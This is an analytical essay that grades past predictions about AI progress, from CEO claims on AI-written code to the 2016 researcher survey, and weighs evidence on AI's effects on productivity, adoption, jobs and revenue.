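In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve (transcript, Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). Fortune (2025) reported that week that the 90% referred to all code produced, which would include code written at banks, hospitals and government offices.

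The first deadline passed in September 2025. That month Amodei said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, though he added that it applied to many teams, not uniformly. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization that had spoken to Anthropic employees, disputed even this qualified claim in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* It estimated that AI had written about 50% of the code Anthropic merged into its shared software, and that teams at 90% were a minority. Including scripts that people run once and throw away, the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

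Redwood expected AI to be writing 90% of Anthropic's merged code nine to 15 months after Amodei's original prediction. Anthropic reported in a securities filing in October 2026 that Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions that September, 18 months after the prediction, though the share may have passed 90% earlier. Amodei's prediction therefore came true at Anthropic, but not by the date he gave. Redwood judged that the prediction looked substantially worse for the software industry as a whole.

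Redwood also estimated the size of the error. If Amodei's median was 4.5 months, he gave the prediction about a 65% chance of coming true within six months. Redwood's reviewer had expected it to fail and guessed that this earned slightly more than one bit of credit over Amodei, meaning the reviewer had given the actual outcome a little over twice the probability Amodei did. By this measure the mistake was moderate, and Redwood was more troubled by Amodei's claim of success than by his excessive optimism.

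The share of code written by AI is also a poor guide to its usefulness. AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code, which raises the percentage much faster than it raises an engineer's output. Redwood guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code. Taylor graded the prediction as false "in the relevant sense" for a similar reason, because the number of lines is not what matters.

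Sam Altman predicted in January 2025 that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year. The prediction is hard to grade because Altman set no threshold for joining, but a fair verdict is that agents joined the programming workforce in 2025 and had little effect on other professions. OpenAI released its ChatGPT agent in July, with a launch announcement that showed it booking a trip, but the AI Futures Project found that such general assistants struggled to attract many users. Programming agents did much better. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was earning over $500 million a year by September 2025, after its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months.

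Elon Musk's forecasts of superhuman AI have slipped further. In 2024 Musk said that AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year". Taylor graded this mostly false, but noted that a system brilliant at some tasks and poor at others is hard to assess. In 2025 Musk predicted digital superintelligence, defined as "smarter than any human at anything", and said "If it doesn't happen this year, next year for sure", which set a deadline of the end of 2026. Less than two months before that deadline, Lifland and colleagues, who are among the most bullish forecasters, gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

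Industry leaders and researchers have also made short-range predictions that were close to right. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said in 2025 that AI "world-class mathematicians" would probably emerge within a year. By October 2026, AI had solved a Millennium Prize Problem and hundreds of other important open problems. Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, expected models to work autonomously for eight-hour days by mid-2026. This slightly underestimated progress if measured at a 50% success rate, where Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours by February 2026. It overestimated progress at an 80% success rate, since no model METR had measured by mid-2026 had an eight-hour horizon at that rate.

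Todd's rule of thumb for the past 18 months is that what company leaders promised in six months arrived in six to 18 months, a pace ratio of between a third and 1. Amodei's prediction about code fits the rule when applied to Anthropic, but Musk's prediction about superintelligence does not. The rule doesn't cover promises with longer deadlines. Anthropic has written that it expects "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Amodei was more cautious at the Council on Foreign Relations, where he gave a timeline of two, three or perhaps four years with 70 or 80% confidence, so that prediction can't be judged wrong before March 2029.

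### Skeptics

Few skeptics attach dates to their views, and those who do mostly predict what AI won't do. Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* (March 2025) is a useful exception. It argues that no known method of improving language models will lead to AGI. It describes models as extremely good at tasks that resemble their training data and unreliable at others, even when a person who could do one could easily do the other.

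Several of its predictions can now be checked. Ruthenis mostly expected models to beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025. The best score then was 40.7%, so Ruthenis, though a skeptic, had overestimated progress. Scores did not reach 94% until September 2026. Ruthenis also expected that further training in reasoning would not lead to "math being solved", and that reports of AI making discoveries on its own would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. Math has not been solved, but the solution of a Millennium Prize Problem shows that the second prediction was wrong for that field. Ruthenis had allowed for this, writing that if AI did solve mathematics, it "might invalidate the rest of my predictions".

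The prediction about GPT-5 is harder to judge because Ruthenis dismissed benchmark gains in advance. Ruthenis expected GPT-5 to improve on GPT-4.5 even less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4, with "meaningless benchmark jumps", and GPT-5 did jump on benchmarks. The essay's claim that gains from training on problems with checkable answers won't carry over to other fields has held up better. Measured progress sped up most after 2024 in programming and mathematics, and nobody has yet shown a comparable acceleration in work that a computer can't check.

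Ruthenis expected rival views to lose most of their plausibility by the end of 2025. In a September 2025 comment on *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (Zvi, 2025), he wrote that he was "more sure of LLMs not scaling to AGI than ever", but still gave about a 20% chance that they would lead to a transformative technology. His main forecast, that language models will be very useful tools in the 2030s and nothing more, cannot be confirmed for years.

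*My AI Predictions for 2027* (Lunt, 2025) makes about two dozen predictions for the end of 2027, mostly about what would not happen. Lunt predicted that AI would not substantially speed up software projects, start to improve itself in any meaningful way, or produce important scientific breakthroughs "except by accident", and that people would broadly agree that language models had reached a plateau. None of these predictions is due for another year, but a prediction that something won't happen can fail early. AI has since produced a proof of a famous problem, so the prediction about breakthroughs has already failed unless that proof counts as an accident. The prediction about self-improvement is also in doubt if METR is right about Anthropic. The evidence on software projects is mixed, and Lunt has been right so far that people can't buy a car that drives itself.

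Lunt expected a plateau because he thought language models were good at "shallow" thinking, such as recall and step-by-step logic, but bad at "deep" thinking, in which the unconscious mind makes a new connection. GPT-3 passes information through 96 layers for each word or piece of a word and never sends it back to an earlier layer. Lunt considered writing out the reasoning a clumsy substitute for doing so. Solving Olympiad problems didn't count against his view, because a model could have seen millions of similar ones. A Millennium Prize Problem is a much better test because there was no solution to remember. Solving one suggests either that models can do what Lunt called deep thinking or that mathematical research needs less of it than he supposed.

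Lunt's criticism of *AI 2027* is stronger. Its supporting documents estimate the time from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher by weighing four possibilities, with probabilities of 15, 25, 30 and 30% and waits of zero, two, five and five years respectively, before allowing for AI's own help. Lunt found only intuition behind these numbers, and suspected that the probabilities were all fairly near 25% because nobody had grounds for preferring one possibility to another. Guesses can still be accurate, and grading tests a forecast however it was made. But the grades so far cover 2025 and 2026, before the scenario reaches these steps, so a ratio of 65% or 75% can't show whether the guesses about them were good.

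Gary Marcus has one clear forecasting success and one clear failure. In 2025 he predicted that by the end of the year "No single system will solve more than 4" of a list of hard tasks that he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage disagreed about. Taylor graded this as correct because AI could pass perhaps one. But Marcus called Schmidt's bold July 2025 forecast about mathematics "pure fantasy", and Todd now counts Schmidt among the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics.

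The skeptics did best on predictions with short deadlines and worst on mathematics. Their misses in mathematics were larger than Amodei's, because his prediction about code at his own company came true about a year late at most, while they had doubted that language models would produce such mathematical results at all.

### A record of twelve-month forecasts

Most public predictions come from people who make a few and publicize the ones that succeed. The State of AI Report is unusual because it has published a batch every year since 2018 and graded them all. Of its 69 predictions, 33 were right, which is 48%, or 57% if each of the 13 partial hits counts as half. Many of them named a particular event or dollar threshold that most people would have thought improbable, so they were harder to get right than questions with even odds, where a coin flip would do about as well.

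The 23 misses had more to do with timing than direction. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the center of American export controls. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. This was also a miss after twelve months, but it came true soon afterwards. The report's forecast about Apple and on-device AI had the right trend but the wrong company.

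Its forecasts about technology have also done better than those about money and governments. Counting partial hits as half, the 2018 to 2024 editions scored 75% on industry (which includes products and adoption), 63% on research, 44% on hardware, and 38% on both investment and geopolitics. The last two categories had only four predictions each, so one different result would change their scores a lot. The latest batch was the weakest for years, with two hits, five partial hits and three misses. So many of the misses were about deals or politics that the record can't show whether people overestimate what models will be able to do.

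### Why dated promises slip

Part of the pattern comes from how predictions are graded, since a prediction that something will happen by a given date can be wrong only by being too early. Incentives also contribute. Redwood points out that Anthropic benefits if people believe that AI is progressing quickly and that its predictions have come true. Ruthenis goes further and argues that AI companies have to keep expectations high to pay for their computers. Skeptics have motives too. A reader of *A Bear Case* replied that the people who wish language models mattered less outnumber those who wish they mattered more. Incentives can't be the whole explanation, because Todd found that leaders' near-term promises were only a little too early. Forecasters with nothing to sell made larger errors by predicting dates that were too late.

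Taylor's preferred explanation for the misses is that people who make notable forecasts about the near future are more likely to expect impressive things from it. This selection effect would produce missed deadlines even if forecasters as a group had no bias. If 100 people's expected dates for some advance were spread evenly over the next ten years, and the advance arrived after five, half would have expected it too early and half too late. But if the ten who expected it within a year made the news, all ten would be wrong, and someone who follows AI through headlines would conclude that forecasters always expect advances too soon.

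Steve Newman argues in *The AI Progress Paradox* (Second Thoughts, 2023) that people can't see the later difficulties in some problems until they have dealt with the earlier ones. His main example is driverless cars. Their success in a 2007 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, started a multibillion-dollar race to develop them. Sixteen years later, they had covered millions of miles on real roads but still weren't ready for general use.

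A self-driving car has to stay in its lane before its makers can learn how it handles windblown trash, and it has to handle trash before it can drive enough miles to encounter many fire crews. Newman knew of nobody who had predicted that people would disable the cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods. One car drove into wet concrete. At the end of 2024, self-driving cars still provided only about one in 370 US ride-hailing trips.

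Honest estimates can lead to missed deadlines when solving problems reveals new ones. Suppose engineers can see ten problems and solve five a month, so they promise to finish in two months. If every two problems they solve reveal one more, they will have to solve 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, or 20 in all, which will take four months. In general, if each solved problem reveals r new ones, with r below 1, the work takes 1/(1 − r) times as long as promised, and the pace ratio is 1 − r. Work promised in six months takes 18 if every three solved problems reveal two more. If r is 1 or more, the engineers never finish, however quickly they work.

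Newman offers this as a possible explanation for the first half of Amara's law. It should apply most to open-ended work where new cases keep arising, such as driving on public roads or handling a company's accounts, and much less to a benchmark or a mathematical conjecture, which is fully specified from the start. This could be why forecasters underestimated scores on FrontierMath in the same months that general-purpose agents disappointed people who had expected them to take on jobs. Newman similarly warned in 2023 that AI might master particular tasks unexpectedly quickly because they turn out not to need general intelligence.

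Newman's own forecast shows how the argument can mislead. He thought language models kept succeeding at the same kind of task, one that a new employee could do in their first five minutes on the job, without background knowledge or revision. He therefore expected AGI to take decades and didn't think larger models of the same kind would get there. Three years later, Claude Opus 4.6 completed about half of the programming tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, and nobody can do tasks that long without revising their work.

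## What AI changes in work and the economy

The first half of the maxim, that people overestimate change in the short run, is most likely to hold for AI's wider effects. Forecasters who underestimate next year's models might still expect changes in work, profits and jobs far too soon.

Epoch AI quotes a 2025 remark by Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast. Patel wrote that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines (those who think AGI is near) expect, but "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict".

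### From a capable model to a changed economy

A model has to be reliable before a company can hand work to it. Suppose a job has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody catches them, the agent completes the job correctly only 36% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 98% of the time. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who worked on self-driving cars at Tesla, calls improving reliability a "march of nines", because each added nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the one before. He told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that his team had got through two or three nines in about five years.

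The company then has to connect the model to its records and software, decide what the model may change without approval, and reorganize work around it. If an insurer's software drafts claim decisions ten times as fast but the same three people approve them, the drafts mostly wait in a longer queue. Employees need to learn when to trust the output, since checking everything can take as long as doing the work themselves. The insurer is still liable for wrong decisions, so it has good reason to keep a person checking even when the model is usually right.

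*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in its developer's tests but badly in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors already suspected. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that where mistakes are this dangerous, AI comes into wide use decades after it is invented.

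### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

The usual historical comparison is with electric power in factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Central power stations opened in the early 1880s, yet around 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories. Their share didn't pass half until about 1920.

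In a steam-powered factory, a large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected them to the machines. Owners at first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and left everything else alone, which saved some energy. The bigger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Engineers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-story buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. But this often meant building a new factory, and few owners would scrap one that still worked. Manufacturing productivity growth sped up sharply in the 1920s, and David attributed about half of the acceleration to the increased use of electric motors.

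The history of electricity fits both halves of Amara's law. An investor in 1885 who expected electric factories within ten years would have been much too early, and one in 1905 who judged electricity by the energy it had saved so far would have badly underestimated its effect in the 1920s. However, people chose electricity as an example because it succeeded, as they did with GPS and steam locomotives.

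People can start using a chatbot without replacing any buildings, so AI could spread much faster than technologies that require it. But digital music suggests that software can also spread slowly. The MP3 format made songs small enough to send over the internet, but as Digitopoly recounts, the music industry had no licenses or payment systems for selling them that way. Record companies fought file sharing in court while their revenue fell, and subscription streaming took about two decades to replace the old business.

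In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain why a new technology can make productivity statistics worse at first. To benefit from it, companies have to train staff, clean up data and redesign procedures. National statistics count the hours employees spend on this work but mostly not the value of what they create.

Suppose a company has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 of output a year, and it moves ten of them to redesigning its procedures. The redesign work isn't counted as output, so measured output falls from $10 million to $9 million and measured productivity falls by 10%. If the redesign later allows all 100 employees to produce 30% more, output rises to $13 million. The statistics then show a gain of 44%, which is too high because they start from a year in which the investment wasn't counted. Brynjolfsson and colleagues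 estimated that, after adjusting for such investment related to computers and software, US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above its official level.

The J-curve makes slow progress hard to interpret. In the early statistics, a technology that is about to produce gains can look identical to one that never will. Signs that companies are reorganizing their work and that their gains grow with experience would be better evidence. Programming is the best place to look for these signs, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records.

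### Programmers with and without AI

In the first half of 2025, METR measured coding uplift in a randomized trial (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen programmers listed real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, which is an uplift of about 0.84.

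The programmers had expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24%, and after finishing, they still believed it had shortened them by 20%. Outside experts did worse. Machine-learning specialists predicted a 38% reduction and economists 39%. They all overestimated how useful the tools already were. Someone who starts from such an estimate will also overestimate how useful the tools will be next year, even if they correctly forecast how fast models improve.

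The trial was a hard test for AI. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards, and the participants knew them well enough to need less help. Only 44% of them had used Cursor, the trial's main AI tool, before. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence that five contributed to the slowdown. They warned that the result didn't mean AI was unhelpful in other settings or that later models would be unhelpful in this one.

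Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the returning programmers and 4% less for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero (from 38% less to 9% more, and from 15% less to 9% more). If the two trials were comparable, the change from 19% more time in the first to 18% less in the second would mean that AI-assisted work had sped up by about 45% in less than a year.

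But METR considers its new data unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50% of participants left out tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. So the experiment missed many of the cases where AI helps most, and METR thinks the true gains were probably larger than its estimates. Some people may also have declined because the pay was $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial.

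*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a whole company for 28 months. In June 2025 its technology chief told the engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) they merged each month within a year. The company had unlimited AI tools and was unusually enthusiastic about them, so the researchers treat its gains as closer to an upper bound than an industry average.

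A study of 802 developers compared each person's output before and after starting to use AI with that of colleagues whose use didn't change in the same months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and then kept growing with use. The main estimate is that AI had raised output by 46% by April 2026, and that changes affecting everyone accounted for the rest of the doubling. Two stricter statistical methods gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, but those methods tend to understate a gain that grows over time.

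The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in the company's projects created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be chance. The older projects are a little like David's old factories, but they also use older programming technology, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

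The company also had to reorganize how it checked code, which took months rather than decades. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while software reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. The share of changes that developers reversed did not rise, which suggests that quality didn't collapse, though that measure would miss many defects.

More code doesn't necessarily mean more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table shows developers' output after they had adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

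| Measure | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally increased, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The new apps may be worse, or people may not have found them yet. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, which could have benefited more.

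Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. An illustrative version is Y = (½X^−3 + ½H^−3)^(−1/3), where X is the amount of code, H is the effort people put into reviewing it, and Y is the amount of reviewed code. All three start at 1. The exponent of −3 matches the researchers' estimate that code and human effort are poor substitutes (an elasticity of substitution of 0.25), but the equal weights are an assumption. If AI doubles the code and people review no more than before, Y rises to 1.21. With unlimited code, Y rises to only 1.26, and another stage of the same kind would reduce that 26% gain to 10%.

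The strongest evidence of large gains comes from the AI companies themselves. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026) used this figure to calculate that, under several standard economic models, coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, but Redwood's point about low-value code makes that doubtful. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the calculation.

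### Business use, profits and jobs

Estimates of how many businesses use AI range from a quarter to nearly nine in ten. The lowest comes from the US Census Bureau, whose latest figure is 25.0% of American workplaces, and over 60% in computing and publishing, according to Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported 17 to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026. Small firms lower the figure. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI last winter, but those firms employed 32% of workers.

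*AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% of the American businesses in the payment company Ramp's data paid for an AI product in September, which is how Ramp's index defines a user. Ramp's customers may be keener on technology than most businesses. The consulting firm McKinsey puts AI use at nearly 90%, based on a survey in which over a third of respondents work for organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue.

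Changes in wording have also made the Census series harder to compare over time. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services", and then broadened the question to cover any business function. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share answering yes rose from around 12% in September 2025 to 30% by February 2026, but much of that jump probably reflects the new question. The share reached 40.7% by early October, a real increase because the wording had not changed again. Later that month the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order, so the newest figures may not be fully comparable either.

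The Census survey also asks businesses whether they expect to use AI in six months, which makes it a rare record of short-term forecasts about diffusion. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels, found that adoption was first slower than businesses expected, then faster, and recently about as fast. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed, so the pace ratio (actual growth divided by expected growth) was less than 0.56. The forecast from late 2025 was within about a percentage point of the actual share. The latest share is 2.3 percentage points above what businesses had forecast, so they now slightly underestimate their own adoption.

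Organizations can use AI without making money from it. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people in May and June. Eighty percent said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organization's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. Over that year, the share whose organizations were extending AI across the business rose from 38% to 44%. The 37% includes any contribution, however small, so the total effect on profits could have grown even though the share stayed flat. The claims about personal productivity are weak evidence, because the programmers in METR's first trial were so wrong about their own.

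Shallow use probably explains some of the gap. In a Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses that had been through the bank's training program, 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their main operations (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). McKinsey found that the 6% of respondents reporting the largest profits from AI came from organizations that had redesigned their work around it, as the J-curve account predicts. But successful companies may be better at redesigning work for other reasons.

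A survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries found even less effect. Research teams, including ones at the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, asked identical questions between November 2025 and January 2026, according to the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. *Firm Data on AI* reports the results: 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had affected neither employment nor productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Executives who used AI themselves averaged only about an hour and a half a week. For the next three years, the surveyed executives expected larger but still modest effects, with AI raising productivity by 1.4% and cutting employment by 0.7%.

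Forecasts of job losses have been too high. In mid-2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to reduce their organization's workforce within a year. A year later, only 14% reported that it had, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*. The two surveys didn't necessarily reach the same people, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason. The share expecting AI to reduce their workforce in the coming year has nevertheless risen to 39%.

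Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports a December OECD survey of more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries. Among firms that used AI, 11% had cut staff in the past year, compared with 12% of firms that didn't. Only 9% of the AI users that had cut staff said AI had played an important part. Some occupations have changed much more. Goldman Sachs found that employment in American call centers was 39% below its earlier trend.

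Goldman also counted 208,000 American layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. This count leaves out companies that simply stopped hiring. Over a slightly longer period, construction jobs linked to data centers rose 319,000 above their normal trend. Lichtenberg concludes that, for now, AI looks more like a boom in investment than a revolution in productivity.

### What revenue shows

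AI companies' revenue is the main evidence against the idea that AI is becoming useful later than expected. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew from about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024 to $100 billion in July 2026, the latter by Todd's count. Based on 2025 revenue, Epoch AI suggests that models are becoming useful faster than people with either short or long timelines predicted.

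A company that keeps increasing its monthly spending on AI probably gets something for it. Revenue may understate the benefits, since it leaves out people who use free versions and any value above the price. But a customer's spending can also grow much faster than its output. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. The spending could still be sensible, because if a developer costs $15,000 a month, an extra $856 pays for itself once the developer's work becomes 6% more valuable. But the growth in Anthropic's revenue from this customer would greatly exaggerate the growth in what the customer got.

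Companies may also be paying for AI because their leaders have told everyone to use it, or because they believe in gains that would not show up in a trial. Some of the money would otherwise have gone to other suppliers. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organization had decided against buying a software product because it could build its own with AI.

The revenue is also still small compared with the economy. Lichtenberg reports that American investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, or 2.1% of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $33 trillion. The two companies' worldwide revenue of $100 billion would be about 0.3% of that. Patel points out that the world's knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and argues that companies would gladly spend trillions on AI that could do the same work. The revenue therefore shows that AI's usefulness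 is growing rapidly from a low base, which is compatible with small effects on the economy as a whole.

### AI that does whole jobs

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that people and institutions will determine how quickly AI changes society, even if its abilities advance rapidly. Their argument doesn't depend on models failing to improve, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they suggest that readers who came round to their view because GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood it. They also write there that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

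Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated this in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative, but expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit its effects more than the speed of technical progress does. They say many heads of AI companies believe superintelligence will remove such obstacles, a view they reject as technological determinism.

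Patel thinks the models themselves are the main obstacle. A human employee becomes valuable over months by learning how a particular company works and correcting mistakes, while a language model mostly starts afresh each time. Patel regards slow diffusion as an excuse for this missing ability, because companies hire strangers all the time without redesigning themselves. An AI system that could learn a job should be easier to take on than a person, since it could read all the company's documents in minutes and share what it learned with its copies. Karpathy also lists the inability to keep learning, along with weak computer skills, among the faults of current agents. He expected these problems to take about ten years to fix, so he spoke of a "decade of agents" when others in the industry were calling 2025 the year of agents.

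If Patel is right, electric motors are a poor guide to AI's effects, because a motor could never replace the engineer who redesigned the factory. Similarly, in the formula for software production, unlimited code raises output by only 26% when people do all the reviewing, but output doubles if AI doubles both the code and the reviewing. Demirer and colleagues accept that the limits they found could loosen if AI takes over later stages. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, compared with 30% for all three generations of tools, so newer tools have already had more effect on finished software.

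Some obstacles would remain even if AI could do whole jobs. AI that wrote, reviewed and released apps without help couldn't make people spend more time using them. A self-driving car does a driver's whole job and requires nothing new of the passenger, but companies still need vehicles and permits. Office work needs fewer permits and no vehicles, so AI that did whole office jobs could spread considerably faster, at least where the employer's liability for mistakes is small.

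The disagreement affects how to interpret effects that arrived late. If organizations are the obstacle, people who expected the effects too early may still have forecast the models well. If missing abilities are the obstacle, those people also overestimated the models, in ways that benchmarks don't reveal. He and colleagues tried to separate the effect of developers' growing experience from that of improvements in the models, but couldn't, because three new models came out while developers were rapidly increasing their use of AI. When they tested a made-up release date in August 2025, a month with no new model, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real dates.

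## Forecasts that look ten years ahead or more

If the second half of the maxim is right, forecasts that look ten years ahead or more should be too low. In mathematics, AI researchers' long-range forecasts have been decades too late. Nobody can yet score long-range forecasts of AI that matches people at everything, or of AI's effect on the economy, because the forecast dates are still years or decades away.

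Older forecasts, by contrast, tended to overestimate progress. Fewer than half of the innovations on Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list came true by 2000, although a list of predicted innovations can't show where forecasters expected too little. Early forecasts of AGI also failed, partly because people kept predicting that it was the same number of years away. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, which put that number at 15 to 25. Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, describes Platt's Law, the observation that forecasts always put such AI about 30 years away. He thinks people like the number because it is soon enough to interest an audience but too far off for anyone to ask which current research will lead to it.

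A forecaster who always predicts AGI in 20 years will err in both directions. If AGI arrives in 2040, the forecasts they made before 2020 will have been too early and the ones they made after 2020 too late. The failure of old AGI forecasts is therefore a poor guide to whether today's forecasts are too early or too late.

### The 2016 survey after ten years

In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. Alexander graded their answers in 2023 and found that as many milestones were earlier than the researchers' median date as were later. Only one result fell outside their 90% range. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best players at the video game Angry Birds by then, but it hadn't.

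The survey's ten-year forecasts have now reached their target date. Fifteen of the 32 median dates were 2026, which suggests that many researchers said "ten years" about anything moderately hard. The table shows a selection from all 32 forecasts. The results up to 2023 are Alexander's, and the grades in the last two rows are new.

| Milestone | Median date given in 2016 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 2020 | not by 2023 |
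| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | mid-2021 | not by 2023 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2023 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2026 | 2021 |
| Transcribe speech in many accents as well as a person | 2026 | 2022 |
| Match the top competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2051 | by 2026 |
| Prove new theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | 2066 | by 2026 |

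The Putnam grade is an inference from other results. AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 and has since solved research problems far harder than any in a student contest. The last row is less certain, because a strict grader might want AI to choose the theorems as well as prove them. Even by that standard, AI is clearly much closer to this milestone than a date of 2066 implied.

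By Alexander's dates, AI reached six of the fifteen ten-year milestones in 2021 or 2022, after five or six years, so progress on those six was almost twice as fast as forecast. The other nine include assembling any Lego set and writing a song that passes for one of Taylor Swift's. If AI misses all nine this year, the ten-year forecasts will have been too early more often than too late, which would count against the maxim. If it has met two of them, more forecasts will have been too late than too early. AI has probably met the milestones for computer speech that passes for a human reader and for convincing pop songs.

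At first sight, the survey as a whole fits Licklider's maxim. Seven of the eight milestones the researchers expected before 2022 came late, some by a year or less, while the two mathematical milestones came decades early. The same people made the short-range and long-range forecasts on the same day, so differences between groups of forecasters can't explain the contrast.

Random error could explain this pattern, however. Suppose that milestones arrive evenly over 40 years, and that researchers guess each date at random from the same 40 years. The milestones they guess for year 5 will arrive in year 20 on average, and so will the ones they guess for year 35. Their short-range forecasts will therefore look too optimistic and their long-range forecasts too pessimistic, as the maxim says, even though the researchers are unbiased.

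Real forecasts contain some knowledge, so the effect should be weaker than in this example, but perhaps not much weaker. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, and Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between how soon the researchers expected a milestone and whether AI had reached it. A milestone's subject also seems to have mattered more than how far off the researchers expected it to be. Most of the milestones that AI hadn't reached by the predicted date involved video games or robots, while most of those it reached early involved language, programming or mathematics.

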